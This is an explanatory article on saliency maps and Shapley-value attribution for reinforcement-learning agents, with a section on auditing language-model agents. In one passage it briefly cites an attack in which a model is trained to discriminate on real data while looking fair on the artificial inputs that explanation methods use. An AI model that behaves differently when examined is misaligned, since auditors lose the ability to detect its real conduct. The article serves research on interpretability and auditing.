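Some chess agents do output a value for every move. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained transformers, the type of network behind language models, on 10 million games with 15 billion annotations from Stockfish 16. Some of these networks predict the value of each move without searching when they play. They suit SARFA better than any agent in the table above. However, they learned by copying Stockfish's estimates, so their values describe how the game should go if those estimates are right, not how it would go if the network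 itself kept playing.

### Logits

Greydanus (2017) says in *visualize atari* that the Atari agents were trained with A3C, an algorithm that learns a policy and a state value together. The code is public, and *Saliency Generation with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a tutorial for the xaitk-saliency software library, reuses it for Breakout. The network outputs one state value and four logits, for doing nothing, firing, moving right and moving left, but no Q-values.

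A softmax turns the logits into π(a | s), the probability of taking action a in state s. Suppose the four logits are (1, 0, 3, 2), and the third is for moving right. The agent then moves right with probability 0.64. If blurring a patch changes the logits to (51, 50, 53, 52), the probability is still 0.64, because the extra 50 cancels. SARFA gives the patch a score of 0. The formula of Iyer and colleagues gives it 3 − 53 = −50, which would mark the patch as very harmful even though the agent's behaviour hasn't changed.

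The absolute level of a Q-function is meaningful because it estimates future reward. The level of A3C's logits is arbitrary, since training adjusts them through the action probabilities, which don't change when the same constant is added to every logit. An explainer who wants a meaningful difference between states can use ln π(a | s), which is the logit with that constant removed.

SARFA's softmax therefore works on logits. In fact it works more naturally there than on Q-values, because the shares it computes are the agent's real action probabilities. (An explainer who fed in the probabilities themselves would get a mess. With four actions, one that the agent takes 97% of the time would get a share of only 0.47.)

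SARFA's scores then have little to do with reward. Suppose a policy network learns the corridor and goes down with probability 0.99 in both s1 and s2. The gap between its logits is ln 99 ≈ 4.6 in each state. According to the Q-values, a mistake lowers the expected return by 0.81 in s1 but only 0.171 in s2, and the logits don't reflect this difference. They show how strongly the agent prefers an action, and that preference can be very strong even when the choice has little effect on the return.

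PPO, another widely used algorithm, also learns a policy and V(s) but no Q-function. An explainer with a simulator can estimate a Q-value by trying an action and adding the reward to γ times V of the next state. This works for ordinary states but not for most perturbed ones, because a simulator can't continue from a frame with a blurred patch in it.

### DQN and soft actor-critic

DQN, the algorithm behind the best-known early Atari agents, comes closest to meeting the assumption that an agent's Q-function can be queried. *Learn to Interpret Atari Agents* (2018) describes a DQN agent as learning the same kind of Q-value as the corridor agent and acting greedily on it. One pass through the network returns the values of all actions, which is what a query should return.

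Even DQN's Q-values need careful interpretation. The original DQN clipped every reward to between −1 and 1 during training, so a seven-point Breakout brick counted the same as a one-point brick. Its Q-values therefore estimate how many rewarding events lie ahead and how soon, not the final score. DQN agents also commonly take a random action a small fraction of the time, and no map of the Q-values can explain those actions. Rainbow, a later combination of improvements to DQN, adds random noise to the network's weights, so repeated queries of the same state can return different Q-values unless the explainer turns the noise off.

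Soft actor-critic, an algorithm popular in robotics, learns a Q-function, but a separate policy network picks the actions. Training pushes that policy towards probabilities proportional to exp(Q(s, a) / β), where β sets how much randomness the agent should keep. In practice the policy may not match this target, and a feature that changes the Q-values may not affect the policy. In that case, a map made from the Q-function explains the value estimates used in training, not the robot's movements. The developers may not ship the Q-function, since the robot can run without it. Its values also include a bonus for future randomness, so they aren't pure estimates of reward.

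Robots raise another difficulty because their actions are usually continuous. A steering angle, for example, can take infinitely many values. The Q-function for such an agent takes a state and one action and returns a single number, so nobody can list all the Q-values, and finding the best action requires a search. For an arm with six joints, trying just 11 settings per joint means evaluating 1.77 million combinations for each state. The score of Iyer and colleagues still works because it needs only the value of the action taken, before and after the perturbation. SARFA compares that action with all the others, so its result depends on which others the explainer samples.

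### Agents that use the past

A single Atari frame doesn't show which way the ball is moving, so DQN takes the last four frames as input. The "state" in Q(s, a) is therefore a short history, and an explainer can alter all of it. If the explainer erases the ball from only the newest frame, the ball suddenly vanishes at the end of the history. To remove the ball consistently, the explainer has to find it in all four frames, where its position differs slightly.

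The A3C agents instead store their history in a recurrent layer, so the explainer can't submit a full state. The original notebook by Greydanus and colleagues loads the memory from the previous frame along with the image, and xaitk-saliency does the same for each blurred frame. The blur therefore affects only the newest image, and the memory still reflects every earlier frame in which that patch was clear. An object can get a low score just because the network has already stored where it was.

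Loading the agent's memory requires more than Q-only access. An explainer that couldn't load it would have to restart the agent and replay the game up to the chosen frame for each patch it scored. For the Breakout frame that xaitk-saliency shows, roughly the 1,070th, scoring 256 patches this way would take about 274,000 passes through the network instead of 257.

### Language-model agents

Many recent agents are language models that book flights, edit code or operate other software. They produce text in small pieces called tokens, and an action such as cancelling a reservation is a sequence of tokens. The state is the whole conversation so far, including the results of earlier actions. A commercial interface returns the tokens and sometimes the log-probabilities of the few most likely tokens, but it doesn't return an estimate of future reward.

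Under certain conditions, log-probabilities can stand in for one. Developers often fine-tune a language model to earn reward while penalising it for drifting from a reference model, usually the version before fine-tuning. If β is the strength of the penalty, the best possible policy satisfies

β ln [π(a | s) / π_ref(a | s)] = Q(s, a) − V(s)

where a is the next token and Q and V include the penalty on later tokens. The right-hand side is an advantage. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q\**, showed that this token-by-token reading also applies to direct preference optimisation, a training method that only compares whole answers, one of which people preferred.

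The formula also requires the reference model's probabilities. Suppose β is 0.1 and a fine-tuned agent's next token is "cancel" with probability 0.6 or "ask" with probability 0.3. If the reference model gave them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.1, the advantage of "cancel" is 0 and that of "ask" is 0.1 × ln 3 = 0.11, so "ask" has the higher Q-value despite being less likely. "Cancel" is more likely only because the reference model already gave it a higher probability, which an explainer can't tell from the final model's probabilities alone. Even with both models, the explainer can compute only advantages, not V(s), and so can't tell whether the agent's expected return is high.

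Rafailov and colleagues note that any language model can be read as a Q-function for some reward. Given any two language models, we can call one the reference and define the reward for each token as the left-hand side of the formula. The other model is then exactly optimal for that reward, with a state value of 0 everywhere. The reading is therefore informative only if that reward is close to the one the developers trained on, which requires training to come near its optimum.

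Another approach doesn't use the agent's own numbers. *Auditing Agent Actions Through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues, 2026) uses small open-weight models of 2 to 3 billion parameters to analyse a closed agent's transcript, without submitting anything to the agent. An auditor asks a specific question about an action. In the paper's flight-booking example, asking which policy allowed a cancellation should lead to a rule about passenger numbers, while asking where the reservation number came from should lead to the customer's message.

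For each question, the method gives a small model the real action and an alternative that leaves out the part in question, and measures how strongly the model favours the real action. It then takes the gradient of that preference with respect to every token of the transcript and gives extra weight to tokens related to the question. This takes two forward passes and one backward pass. Removing one step of the transcript at a time, the equivalent of removing chess pieces, took about 41 forward passes on average.

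Liu and colleagues built a benchmark of 1,396 such questions, with 1,041 held out for the final evaluation, and tested mainly on transcripts of GPT-4.1, a closed OpenAI model. Three small models together, with another language model settling disagreements, found the correct source 64.5% of the time. Among the larger models that only read the transcript and answered, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best, at 60.4%, and GPT-4.1 scored 57.1% on its own transcripts. Claude was slightly better than the combined small models at finding the steps between source and action. With one of the three small models, plain removal put the correct source first 45% of the time, compared with 38% for the gradient method.

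The correct answers in this benchmark are annotations that GPT-5.6 drafted and people checked, based on the visible transcript. Liu and colleagues state that their traces are distinct from the causes inside the acting model. On transcripts from open-weight agents, where they could also use the acting model for the analysis, some of the small substitute models found the annotated source more reliably than the acting model did, even though they agreed less with the agent about what to do. This suggests that the score measures how well a model can trace information through a document, which is useful to an auditor but does little to explain why the agent acted.

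## What does it mean to remove a feature?

A Q-function accepts only complete states. No chess position can represent "the same board, but with the piece on d1 unknown", and no pixel value can represent "no information here". To remove a feature, an explainer therefore has to submit some other complete state, and the feature's score depends on which one.

Darkening the pixel for the wall lamp in the corridor gives the network the same input it receives when the lamp is off, so it doesn't remove the lamp from the input. The score therefore compares "lamp on" with "lamp off". If the lamp is already off in the state being explained, darkening the pixel changes nothing, and the lamp scores zero however strongly the network depends on it.

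### Ways of removing a feature

| Perturbation | State the agent receives | Question the score answers |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting a chess piece | The same board with one square emptied | How would the moves compare if this piece were off the board? |
| Black or grey patch | A frame with a plain square in it | What happens when a blank square covers this area? |
| Blur | A frame with one area smeared | How much does the fine detail here matter? |
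| Random noise | A frame or sensor reading with random errors | How much does the output depend on exact values here? |
| Painting over an object | A frame with background where the object was | What if this object weren't there? |
| Filling in with a generative model | A frame with new, plausible content in one area | What if this area held something else that fits the rest? |

Puri and colleagues say that a perturbation should remove information without introducing any, which is hard to achieve. Deleting a chess piece shows the agent an empty square instead of hiding what stood there, and it also opens every line through that square. If a white pawn stands in front of a white rook, deleting the pawn leaves White a pawn down but gives the rook more room, so the pawn's score mixes the two effects.

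Plain patches have a similar problem. Greydanus and colleagues object that a constant colour adds new edges and colours to the image, and that a grey square might make a classifier more confident that the image shows an elephant. How much a patch adds depends on the game. Breakout has a black background, so a black patch over the ball erases it. Pong has a brown background, so the same patch leaves a dark square that never appears in the game.

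Greydanus and colleagues use blur to avoid this. They compute each pixel of the perturbed frame as

Φ = I × (1 − M) + A × M

where I is the original frame, A is a blurred copy of it, and M is a mask that is highest at the chosen spot and fades with distance. If the mask peaks at 1, the blurred copy supplies all of the centre pixel, 61% of a pixel five steps away and 14% of one ten steps away. They interpret the result as spatial uncertainty: blurring the ball in Pong makes the policy less certain about where the ball is.

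That description is less accurate for small objects, which the blur almost erases. The blur spreads each pixel over a bell curve with a standard deviation of three pixels, which leaves a one-pixel ball with about 2% of its original contrast at the brightest point. Blurring changes nothing deep inside a large area of a single colour, however, so the area scores zero there even if its colour matters a great deal.

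Huber and colleagues call this method "Noise Sensitivity", although it involves no randomness. Random noise would suit an agent that reads sensors, because such an agent might actually receive a slightly wrong speed or distance. But the scores would vary between random draws, so the explainer would have to average over many. With 20 draws for each of 256 patches, a map would take 5,121 queries instead of 257.

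Painting over whole objects, as Iyer and colleagues did in Ms. Pac-Man, gives more natural frames and a question that people readily understand. But *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention* (2025) points out that the object finder often needs an expert to specify the categories of object, or the maximum number of them, in advance. The explainer must also know what lies behind the object. If a ghost is on a row of dots, painting over the ghost with plain background also deletes the dots.

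A generative model can replace a removed feature with content that fits its surroundings. Sarpong and Commey (2026) discuss one such technique for images, FIDO-CA, in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of methods that divide a prediction among its inputs. The technique requires an additional model that someone has to validate. For a game-playing agent, that model would also need training frames from the game.

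*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) found that, for a breast-scan classifier, the ranking of saliency methods depended on what replaced the removed features.

### What deletion leaves out

Puri and colleagues acknowledge that their method, SARFA, can't show that an empty square matters, because there is nothing on it to remove. Yet empty squares are often essential in chess. A rook, for example, can cross the board only if every square on its path is empty. Puri and colleagues suggest that future work could add pieces to empty squares, but that requires choosing which piece to add. A white pawn on the path would block a white rook, but the rook could capture a black pawn. Leaving out kings, up to ten different pieces could be added to each empty square, and each could produce a different score.

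Some removals produce states that the game doesn't allow, such as Pong without a paddle. In chess, Puri and colleagues skip any removal that would leave an illegal position, which rules out removing the kings and some other pieces. Suppose it is White's turn, and a black knight stands between a white rook and the black king. Removing the knight would leave Black in check on White's turn, which is illegal because a player may not end a turn with their own king in check. The knight therefore gets no score, and neither does any other black piece that White has pinned to the king. This is a serious gap because a pin is often the reason for a move.

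Puri and colleagues also acknowledge that a perturbation may produce a state unlike those the agent normally encounters. This is less of a problem for Stockfish than for a neural network. Stockfish can search ahead from any legal position, so its score for White without a queen is a reasonable estimate of how that game would go. A network that was never trained on such positions can only extrapolate from the ones it was trained on.

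### Why learned Q-values are unreliable in unfamiliar states

DQN learns by moving Q(s, a) towards the reward it received plus γ times the largest Q-value in the next state. It makes these corrections only for states the agent visited. Because the network uses the same weights for all inputs, each correction also changes its output for inputs it has never received, but nothing checks whether those outputs are sensible.

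Researchers have studied this problem most closely in offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from a fixed record of past experience and can't try actions itself. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, introduced the term *extrapolation error* for the unrealistic values that a network gives to state-action pairs missing from its data. They point out that an estimate can be arbitrarily bad if the data contain no similar pairs.

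In one experiment, two agents learned to control Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, at the same time and from identical data, but only one chose the actions that produced the data. The other performed much worse in every trial. When its policy favoured an action that the data didn't cover, the training target used the network's own estimate of that action's value, and the error in that estimate spread to others. If the agent that chose the actions overvalued one, it would try that action, collect less reward than expected and lower its estimate.

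An agent that learns by playing can correct an overestimated Q-value by trying the action, but it can't correct its Q-values for a blurred frame this way, because the game never produces one.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that a learned Q-function may give unsupported actions a high value because the training targets contain too little data to correct it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) makes the same point about unfamiliar inputs in general, which can receive high values "without any corrective signal". It describes the usual remedy, pessimism, which subtracts a penalty from the Q-value wherever data are scarce. When a pessimistic agent gives a rejected action a low Q-value, an explainer can't tell from that value alone whether the action is bad or merely unfamiliar.

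Most of this research concerns unfamiliar actions in familiar states, whereas a perturbation creates an unfamiliar state, so the analogy is imperfect. A perturbed frame never appears in training, so an error there can't feed back into the agent's other estimates, and there is no particular reason to expect the runaway values that Fujimoto and colleagues observed. But *Q-Measure-Learning for Continuous State RL* (2026) provides direct evidence that Q-values can still be wrong in unfamiliar states. A program learned to manage an inventory while visiting only one corner of the possible stock levels, and its Q-values were accurate there but wrong in the opposite corner.

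In *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018) ran the experiment closest to a saliency perturbation. They trained deep Q-networks on Amidar, an Atari game in which the player fills in the segments of a grid while avoiding five enemies. They then started the agent in states it could never have reached in training, which they created by removing one to four enemies, moving an enemy along its path, or filling in a few segments. For each start, they compared the network's estimate of the state's value with the reward the agent went on to collect.

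In the unaltered game, the errors were small and centred on zero. In the altered states, the network always overestimated. Some of the changes also ruined its play. In one example, filling in a single segment in advance should have made the level slightly easier to finish, but it cut the agent's reward by a factor of about ten.

An object-based saliency map scores an object, such as an enemy, by removing it from the state. Suppose the network correctly values a state at 10 and estimates 15 for the same state without the enemy, when the true value without it is 12. The difference formula of Iyer and colleagues gives the enemy a score of −5, but its true effect is −2. The score accurately describes the network's estimates but is a poor guide to what the enemy does in the game. A blurred frame has no true value to compare with the estimate, since the game can't continue from it.

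### Two agents that play alike

Suppose a state has two features, x1 and x2, each either 0 or 1, and that they are always equal in play. The agent only ever meets (0, 0) and (1, 1). It can wait, which is always worth 1.5, or jump. Consider two possible Q-functions for jumping:

Q1 = 2x1

Q2 = x1 + x2

Both functions give 0 in (0, 0) and 2 in (1, 1), so an agent with either one waits in (0, 0) and jumps in (1, 1). No amount of data from play can show which of the two functions an agent has.

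Now compute a saliency map for jumping in state (1, 1), setting one feature at a time to 0:

| State submitted | Occurs in play | Q1 | Q2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), the original | Yes | 2 | 2 |
| (0, 1), without x1 | No | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 0), without x2 | No | 2 | 1 |

Removing x1 lowers Q1 by 2, and removing x2 leaves it unchanged. Removing either feature lowers Q2 by 1. So only x1 matters according to the map for Q1, while both features matter equally according to the map for Q2. The function 102x1 − 100x2 also equals 0 at (0, 0) and 2 at (1, 1), but its scores are 102 and −100.

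The function an agent learns depends on details of training that have nothing to do with the game, such as the starting weights. If a program learns one weight for each feature by gradient descent, every correction changes both weights by the same amount, because the features are always equal. If both weights start at 0, they finish at 1 and 1, which gives Q2. If the first starts 2 above the second, it stays 2 above, and they finish at 2 and 0, which gives Q1.

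In Pong, for example, the opponent's paddle stays at nearly the same height as the ball. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) explain in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* that the game's built-in opponent moves its paddle up when the ball is above it and down when the ball is below. Agents trained with PPO use this paddle to estimate the height of the ball, but their saliency maps highlight the ball and both paddles, which makes it look as if they follow everything a human player would.

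Experimenters exposed this by hiding the opponent or changing how it moved, which made the agents play worse. Blüml and colleagues built a version of Pong in which the opponent stands still while the ball travels towards the agent, and similar variations of many other games. Across 17 games, every type of agent they tested, including DQN, did worse on the variations, most of which they had designed to be simpler than the originals.

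In the two-feature example, such a change to the game might produce the state (1, 0). An agent with Q1 would still jump, since 2 is more than 1.5, but an agent with Q2 would wait. The different saliency maps for Q1 and Q2 therefore reflect a real difference between the agents, though it never appears in ordinary play.

### Replacing a feature with values from play

Instead of always setting a missing feature to 0, an explainer can average over the values that the feature takes in play. There are two ways to do this. *Marginal* replacement ignores the rest of the state:

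Q_marginal = Σ P(xᵢ = v) × Q(v, x_rest, a)

*Conditional* replacement takes the rest of the state into account:

Q_conditional = Σ P(xᵢ = v | x_rest) × Q(v, x_rest, a)

Both sums run over the possible values v of feature i. P is how often a value occurs in the agent's play, and x_rest is all the other features, which keep their original values. The feature's score is the original Q-value minus the average.

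Suppose each feature equals 1 with probability one half. For marginal replacement of x1 in state (1, 1), the explainer queries (0, 1) and (1, 1) and averages the two answers. For Q1 the average is 1, so x1 scores 2 − 1 = 1. For Q2 the average is 1.5, so x1 scores 2 − 1.5 = 0.5. For conditional replacement, x1 stays at 1 because x2 = 1 implies x1 = 1, so x1 scores 0 under both functions.

| Replacement | Scores of x1 and x2 under Q1 | Scores of x1 and x2 under Q2 |
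|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Marginal | 1, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Conditional | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Conditional replacement treats Q1 and Q2 alike because it gives weight only to states that occur in play, where the two functions agree. The same is true of any two Q-functions that agree on all such states.

It is odd that both features score zero, since together they fully determine what the agent does. Each scores zero because it is redundant when the other is known. Removing both gives an average of 1 and so a joint score of 1. Shapley values, which are based on removing features in every combination, would split that score evenly between the two. Redundancy would also lower scores in DQN's four-frame input. The three older frames largely determine where the ball is in the newest one, so conditional replacement would put the ball back roughly where it was, and the newest image of the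 ball would score close to zero.

Conditional replacement also requires knowing which feature values occur together when the agent plays, and Q-only access doesn't provide this. A query for (0, 1) returns an ordinary number even though that state never occurs. Marginal replacement strictly needs data from play too, but unlike with conditional replacement, an explainer who has none can use a fixed value or a plausible range instead and still learn how the function responds.

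Beechey and Şimşek (2025), in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, apply conditional replacement to an agent using states collected while it follows its policy. In a large state space, hardly any two of these states match exactly on the known features, so they train a second network to estimate the agent's average output over matching states. This network receives states with some features replaced by a value that never occurs in play, and it learns to predict the agent's output for the full state. Full states that differ only in their hidden features give the network the same input, so it learns to predict the average of their outputs, which is the conditional average. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) proves that, of all estimates based only on the known features, this average has the lowest mean squared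 error relative to the agent's own value prediction.

Someone explaining a chess engine could collect such samples by letting the engine play against itself under the known rules.

### True to the model or true to the data?

Researchers who explain ordinary predictive models have argued for years about whether to use marginal or conditional replacement. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) sets out both sides, calling marginal replacement "interventional" and conditional replacement "observational". *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still describes the question as controversial.

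The main objection to conditional replacement is that it can give credit to features the model doesn't use. Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict whether people would die within five years from their age, income, blood pressure and waist size. Body mass index (BMI) wasn't an input, but conditional replacement still gave it some of the credit because it correlates with the inputs. Crediting BMI is wrong if the goal is to explain what the model computes, but it could help an auditor find out whether a model indirectly depends on a sensitive characteristic that its developers left out.

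The main objection to marginal replacement is that it tests the model on impossible inputs, such as (0, 1) in the two-feature example. Sarpong and Commey describe a model's behaviour on such inputs as "extrapolation, not interpretation". They also cite an attack that exploits this problem, in which a developer trains a model to discriminate on real data but not on the unrealistic inputs that explanation methods submit.

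Chen and colleagues argue that the right choice depends on the purpose, and give an experiment for each side. In the first, they trained a model to predict which borrowers would default on a loan. For each applicant, they ranked the features by importance and set the top ones to their average values, one after another. The predicted risk fell much faster with the marginal ranking, which therefore suits applicants who want to know which features raise their predicted risk. However, the test favours marginal replacement, because both change a feature without changing the features correlated with it.

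Chen and colleagues' other experiment used gene measurements from leukaemia patients. They picked 40 of 1,000 genes and simulated a drug response that depended only on those 40. They then fitted a lasso model, which tends to use one feature from a correlated group and leave out the others, much as Q1 does. The conditional ranking recovered more of the 40 genes because it also gave credit to correlated genes that the model had left out. They could get a similar benefit from marginal replacement by fitting an elastic net, which spreads weight over correlated features as Q2 does. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, while preparing the conditional calculation took six hours on a laptop.

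For a reinforcement learning agent, marginal or fixed-value replacement suits debugging. A developer wants to know whether the network has learned Q1 or Q2, because that determines what the agent will do if the opponent's paddle stops following the ball. Conditional replacement suits explaining how the agent behaves in the situations it actually encounters, for example to a player who wants to know when the agent jumps. The difference between Q1 and Q2 is irrelevant for that purpose. If the features are independent of each other, the two approaches give the same scores.

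An explainer that can only query the Q-function can't use conditional replacement, so in practice the maps in this field describe the Q-function and not the agent's behaviour. They are most useful for debugging when the agent might encounter the altered state. That makes a stationary paddle worth testing, but a grey square over the paddle is worth testing only if something could block the agent's view.

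## Does removing features in combination give better answers?

The saliency formulas of Iyer, Greydanus, Puri and their colleagues all remove one feature at a time, so they can miss a feature when another can take its place. Suppose a chess move is worth 5 if at least one of two pieces guards its destination square, and 1 if neither does. Removing either guard alone leaves the value at 5, so each scores 0 on the plain difference formula. The saliency map therefore shows both pieces as irrelevant, although removing both would make the move a blunder.

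Now suppose the opponent attacks the square twice, so the move needs both guards. Removing either one lowers the value to 1, so each guard scores 4. The scores add up to 8, twice what the guards contribute together.

| Guards on the board | Value of the move if one guard is enough | Value if the move needs both |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 5 | 5 |
| Only guard 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Only guard 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Neither | 1 | 1 |
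| *Score of each guard from single removal* | *0* | *4* |

### The Shapley value

Lloyd Shapley worked out a way of dividing credit in such cases in 1953, for players who earn something together. Applied to a chessboard, it starts with the pieces off the board and puts them back one at a time, in a random order. A piece's Shapley value is the average change in the output at the moment it returns, over all possible orders. For n features, the formula is

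φᵢ = Σ [|C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n!] × [v(C with i) − v(C)]

The sum runs over every set C of the other features, and |C| is the number of features in C. The *characteristic function* v(C) is the output when only the features in C are present. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in C return before feature i.

If one guard is enough, whichever guard returns first raises the value from 1 to 5, and the other adds nothing. Each guard returns first in half the orders, so its Shapley value is (4 + 0) / 2 = 2. If the move needs both guards, the one that returns first adds nothing and the other adds 4, so each guard's Shapley value is again (0 + 4) / 2 = 2.

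The Shapley value therefore identifies the guards that single removal missed, and its scores add up to the 4 points that the guards are worth together. But the scores are (2, 2) in both positions, so a player can't tell from them whether one guard can safely move away. The four raw Q-values show this directly.

A separate number for the interaction between the guards recovers the difference:

Q(both) − Q(only guard 1) − Q(only guard 2) + Q(neither)

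This is 5 − 5 − 5 + 1 = −4 if one guard is enough, and 5 − 1 − 1 + 1 = 4 if the move needs both. A negative number means the features can replace each other, and a positive one means they depend on each other. With 20 removable pieces, testing every pair takes 211 queries: one for the original board, 20 with one piece missing and 190 with two missing. Testing pairs would still miss a case where any one of three guards is enough, because removing two of them changes nothing.

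Shapley proved that his rule is the only one with these four properties: the scores add up to the total, interchangeable features get equal scores, a feature that never changes anything gets zero, and the scores for a weighted sum of two outputs are the weighted sums of their separate scores. Because of the last property, an explainer can find out why an agent preferred action A to action B by computing Shapley values for both Q-values from the same queries and subtracting them. Adding the same constant to every action's Q-value in a state distorts the score of Iyer and colleagues, but the constant cancels in this subtraction.

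### The number of queries

Testing each piece alone on a board with 20 pieces besides the kings takes 20 removals, but those pieces have 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 subsets. Explainers usually sample random orders for removing the pieces instead of testing every subset. One order of 20 pieces takes at most 21 queries, so 10,000 queries are enough for about 500 orders. If a guard adds 4 in half the orders and 0 in the rest, its average over 500 orders has a standard error of about 0.09.

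In *Towards Piece-by-Piece Explanations for Chess Positions with SHAP*, Spinnato samples at most 10,000 boards with pieces removed per position and gives Stockfish 17.1 a tenth of a second to evaluate each. This takes up to 17 minutes, whereas evaluating every subset of 20 pieces would take 29 hours. Spinnato converts Stockfish's scores into White's chance of winning and uses a board with only the kings, where that chance is 0.5, as the baseline. In one position, a black rook hemmed in by pawns contributes 0.32 to Black's side, while a free white rook contributes 0.56 to White's. In another, a white pawn on f4 helps Black because it blocks checkmates that White could otherwise give on several of the sampled boards.

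Many of the altered boards are illegal. In those cases, Spinnato gives the move to the other side, and if the position is still illegal, sets its value to 0.5. Both fixes can distort the scores, because whose turn it is can decide a chess position, and 0.5 is a poor guess for a board on which White is a queen ahead. The formula also gives the same total weight to each possible number of remaining pieces, so half of a piece's score comes from boards on which most of the other pieces are gone. Such boards are especially unfamiliar to a neural network trained on ordinary games.

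Spinnato warns that a piece's Shapley value is not the amount the evaluation would change if that piece were removed. Removing the piece and evaluating the position again measures that change directly. *PAWN* (2026) still defines a chess piece's value as the engine's evaluation with the piece minus its evaluation without it.

### Behaviour, outcomes and predictions

*A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, by Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, presents SVERL, a framework that divides credit among features for three outputs: what the agent does (*behaviour*), the return it goes on to collect (*outcome*), and an estimate of that return (*prediction*). Each output has its own characteristic function. All three functions use conditional replacement, which fills in the unknown features from states that the agent visits.

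| Target | Characteristic function v(C) in state s | What it takes besides Q-values |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | The average probability of the action over visited states that match s on the features in C | How often the agent visits each state |
| Prediction | The average estimated state value over the same states | The same |
| Outcome | The expected return from s if the agent uses those averaged probabilities in s and its normal policy everywhere else | The same, plus interaction with the environment |

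A greedy agent's Q-values give both its action and its estimate of the state's value. Finding the outcome when the agent acts differently in s requires a trial or simulation. If the agent never returns to s, weighting its Q-values by the altered action probabilities avoids this and gives the agent's own estimate of the outcome, which is only as accurate as the Q-values.

The main worked example is a self-driving car that passes two junctions. The sign at the first shows a right arrow and a distance of 10 miles, and the sign at the second shows a left arrow and 2 miles. Each turn gives a reward of −1 and reaching the destination gives a reward of 10, so the expected return is 8 at the first junction and 9 at the second. Both turns at the first junction lead to the destination by equally long routes, but a wrong turn at the second takes the car off the map.

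| Shapley values of direction and distance | First junction | Second junction |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour (the turn taken) | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25, 0.25 |
| Outcome | 0, 0 | 2.5, 2.5 |
| Prediction | −0.25, −0.25 | 0.25, 0.25 |

The sign at the first junction influences which way the car turns, but not how long the trip takes, so its outcome scores are zero. At the second junction, a car without access to either feature would turn left half the time, for an expected return of (9 − 1) / 2 = 4 instead of 9. The two features share the difference of 5. The prediction scores are negative at the first junction because a return of 8 is below the car's average of 8.5.

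Beechey, Smith and Şimşek describe the car as following the arrows and ignoring the distances, yet the distance gets half the credit for every turn. It gets this credit because it correlates with a feature the car does use. Body mass index gets credit for the same reason in Chen and colleagues' mortality model.

The same feature can get large scores of opposite sign depending on which of the three targets is explained, as a small version of the code-breaking game Mastermind shows. The hidden code has two letters, each A or B. An agent guesses AA and learns that one letter is right. This clue gets a large positive score for behaviour and for the outcome, because it rules out some codes and guides the next guess. It gets a large negative score for the prediction, because it leaves two possible codes, whereas learning that no letters were right would have left only BB.

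Beechey, Smith and Şimşek criticise earlier work on the same grounds. Several researchers had applied SHAP, a software package for computing Shapley values, to an agent's value function, which explains the agent's predictions but, they point out, does not reliably explain its behaviour. Their counterexample is a perfect Tic-Tac-Toe player facing a perfect opponent. Every game ends in a draw, so every state is worth 0 and every square gets a prediction score of 0, even when the agent must block a line or lose. But the outcome scores in that situation are highest for the opponent's two marks on the line.

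The objection applies to maps of the state value, but an explainer with all the Q-values can also compare actions. If a loss gives a reward of −1, the blocking move has a Q-value of 0 and every other move has −1. This difference shows that the choice is critical, even though the state value is always the same.

Clearly defined scores can still be misread. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek report that in an earlier paper on SVERL they accidentally swapped the scores for a taxi's x and y coordinates and discussed the swapped numbers as if they made sense. They now recommend treating any interpretation of the scores as a hypothesis to test.

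### Learning the scores instead of computing them

Computing exact SVERL scores requires summing over all subsets of features and averaging over the state space for each subset. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek did this for Minesweeper on a 4-by-4 grid, which has 16 features and about 175,000 states, and they describe this size as close to the feasible limit. *BXRL* (2026), which reviews the method, puts the limit at around 20 features.

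FastSVERL, which Beechey and Şimşek introduced in November 2025, trains neural networks to approximate the scores. One is their network for conditional replacement, which supplies the characteristic function. Another takes a full state and outputs a score for every feature. It is trained on random sets of features so that the scores in each set C add up to v(C) minus the value with no features. A correction then spreads any remaining error equally over all the features so that their scores add up to the right total.

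The two guards show why this works. If one guard is enough, each guard alone raises the value by 4, so the second network learns scores of 4 and 4. Their sum is 8 but should be 4, so the correction subtracts 2 from each. If the move needs both guards, the network learns 0 and 0, and the correction adds 2 to each.

Computing outcome scores requires a third network, which estimates returns for an agent that observes only some features in one chosen state. This network learns from either new interaction with the environment or stored experience.

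Beechey and Şimşek checked the accuracy on a version of Mastermind with 8 features and 53 states, where they could also compute exact scores. The mean squared error fell below 0.01 for all three networks. An error of 0.01 is still large enough to matter for behaviour, since it corresponds to a typical error of 0.1 in a probability, and the scores in the road-sign example were only 0.25. The errors also build up, because a network that learns from another network's approximations is less accurate than one that learns from exact values.

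The number of training updates grows slowly with the size of the game. Mastermind games with 24, 30 and 36 features, the largest with at least 280 billion states, took about 1.1 to 1.3 million updates for the characteristic function network and 0.7 to 0.8 million for the score network. After training, explaining a state takes one pass through the score network. Nobody can compute exact scores for games this large, so the low training error only shows that the score network is consistent with the characteristic function network.

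To explain behaviour and predictions, FastSVERL needs the agent's outputs and states from its play, but no gradients or weights. States left over from training can be used instead. Weighting them by how likely the final policy is to take the recorded actions reduced the error, but fresh play still gave better results. Beechey and Şimşek also tried replacing the characteristic network with a single visited state, drawn each time to match the known features. In the small Mastermind game, this halved the training time and was as accurate as using exact values. Matching states are easy to find among this game's 53 states, but would be very rare among billions.

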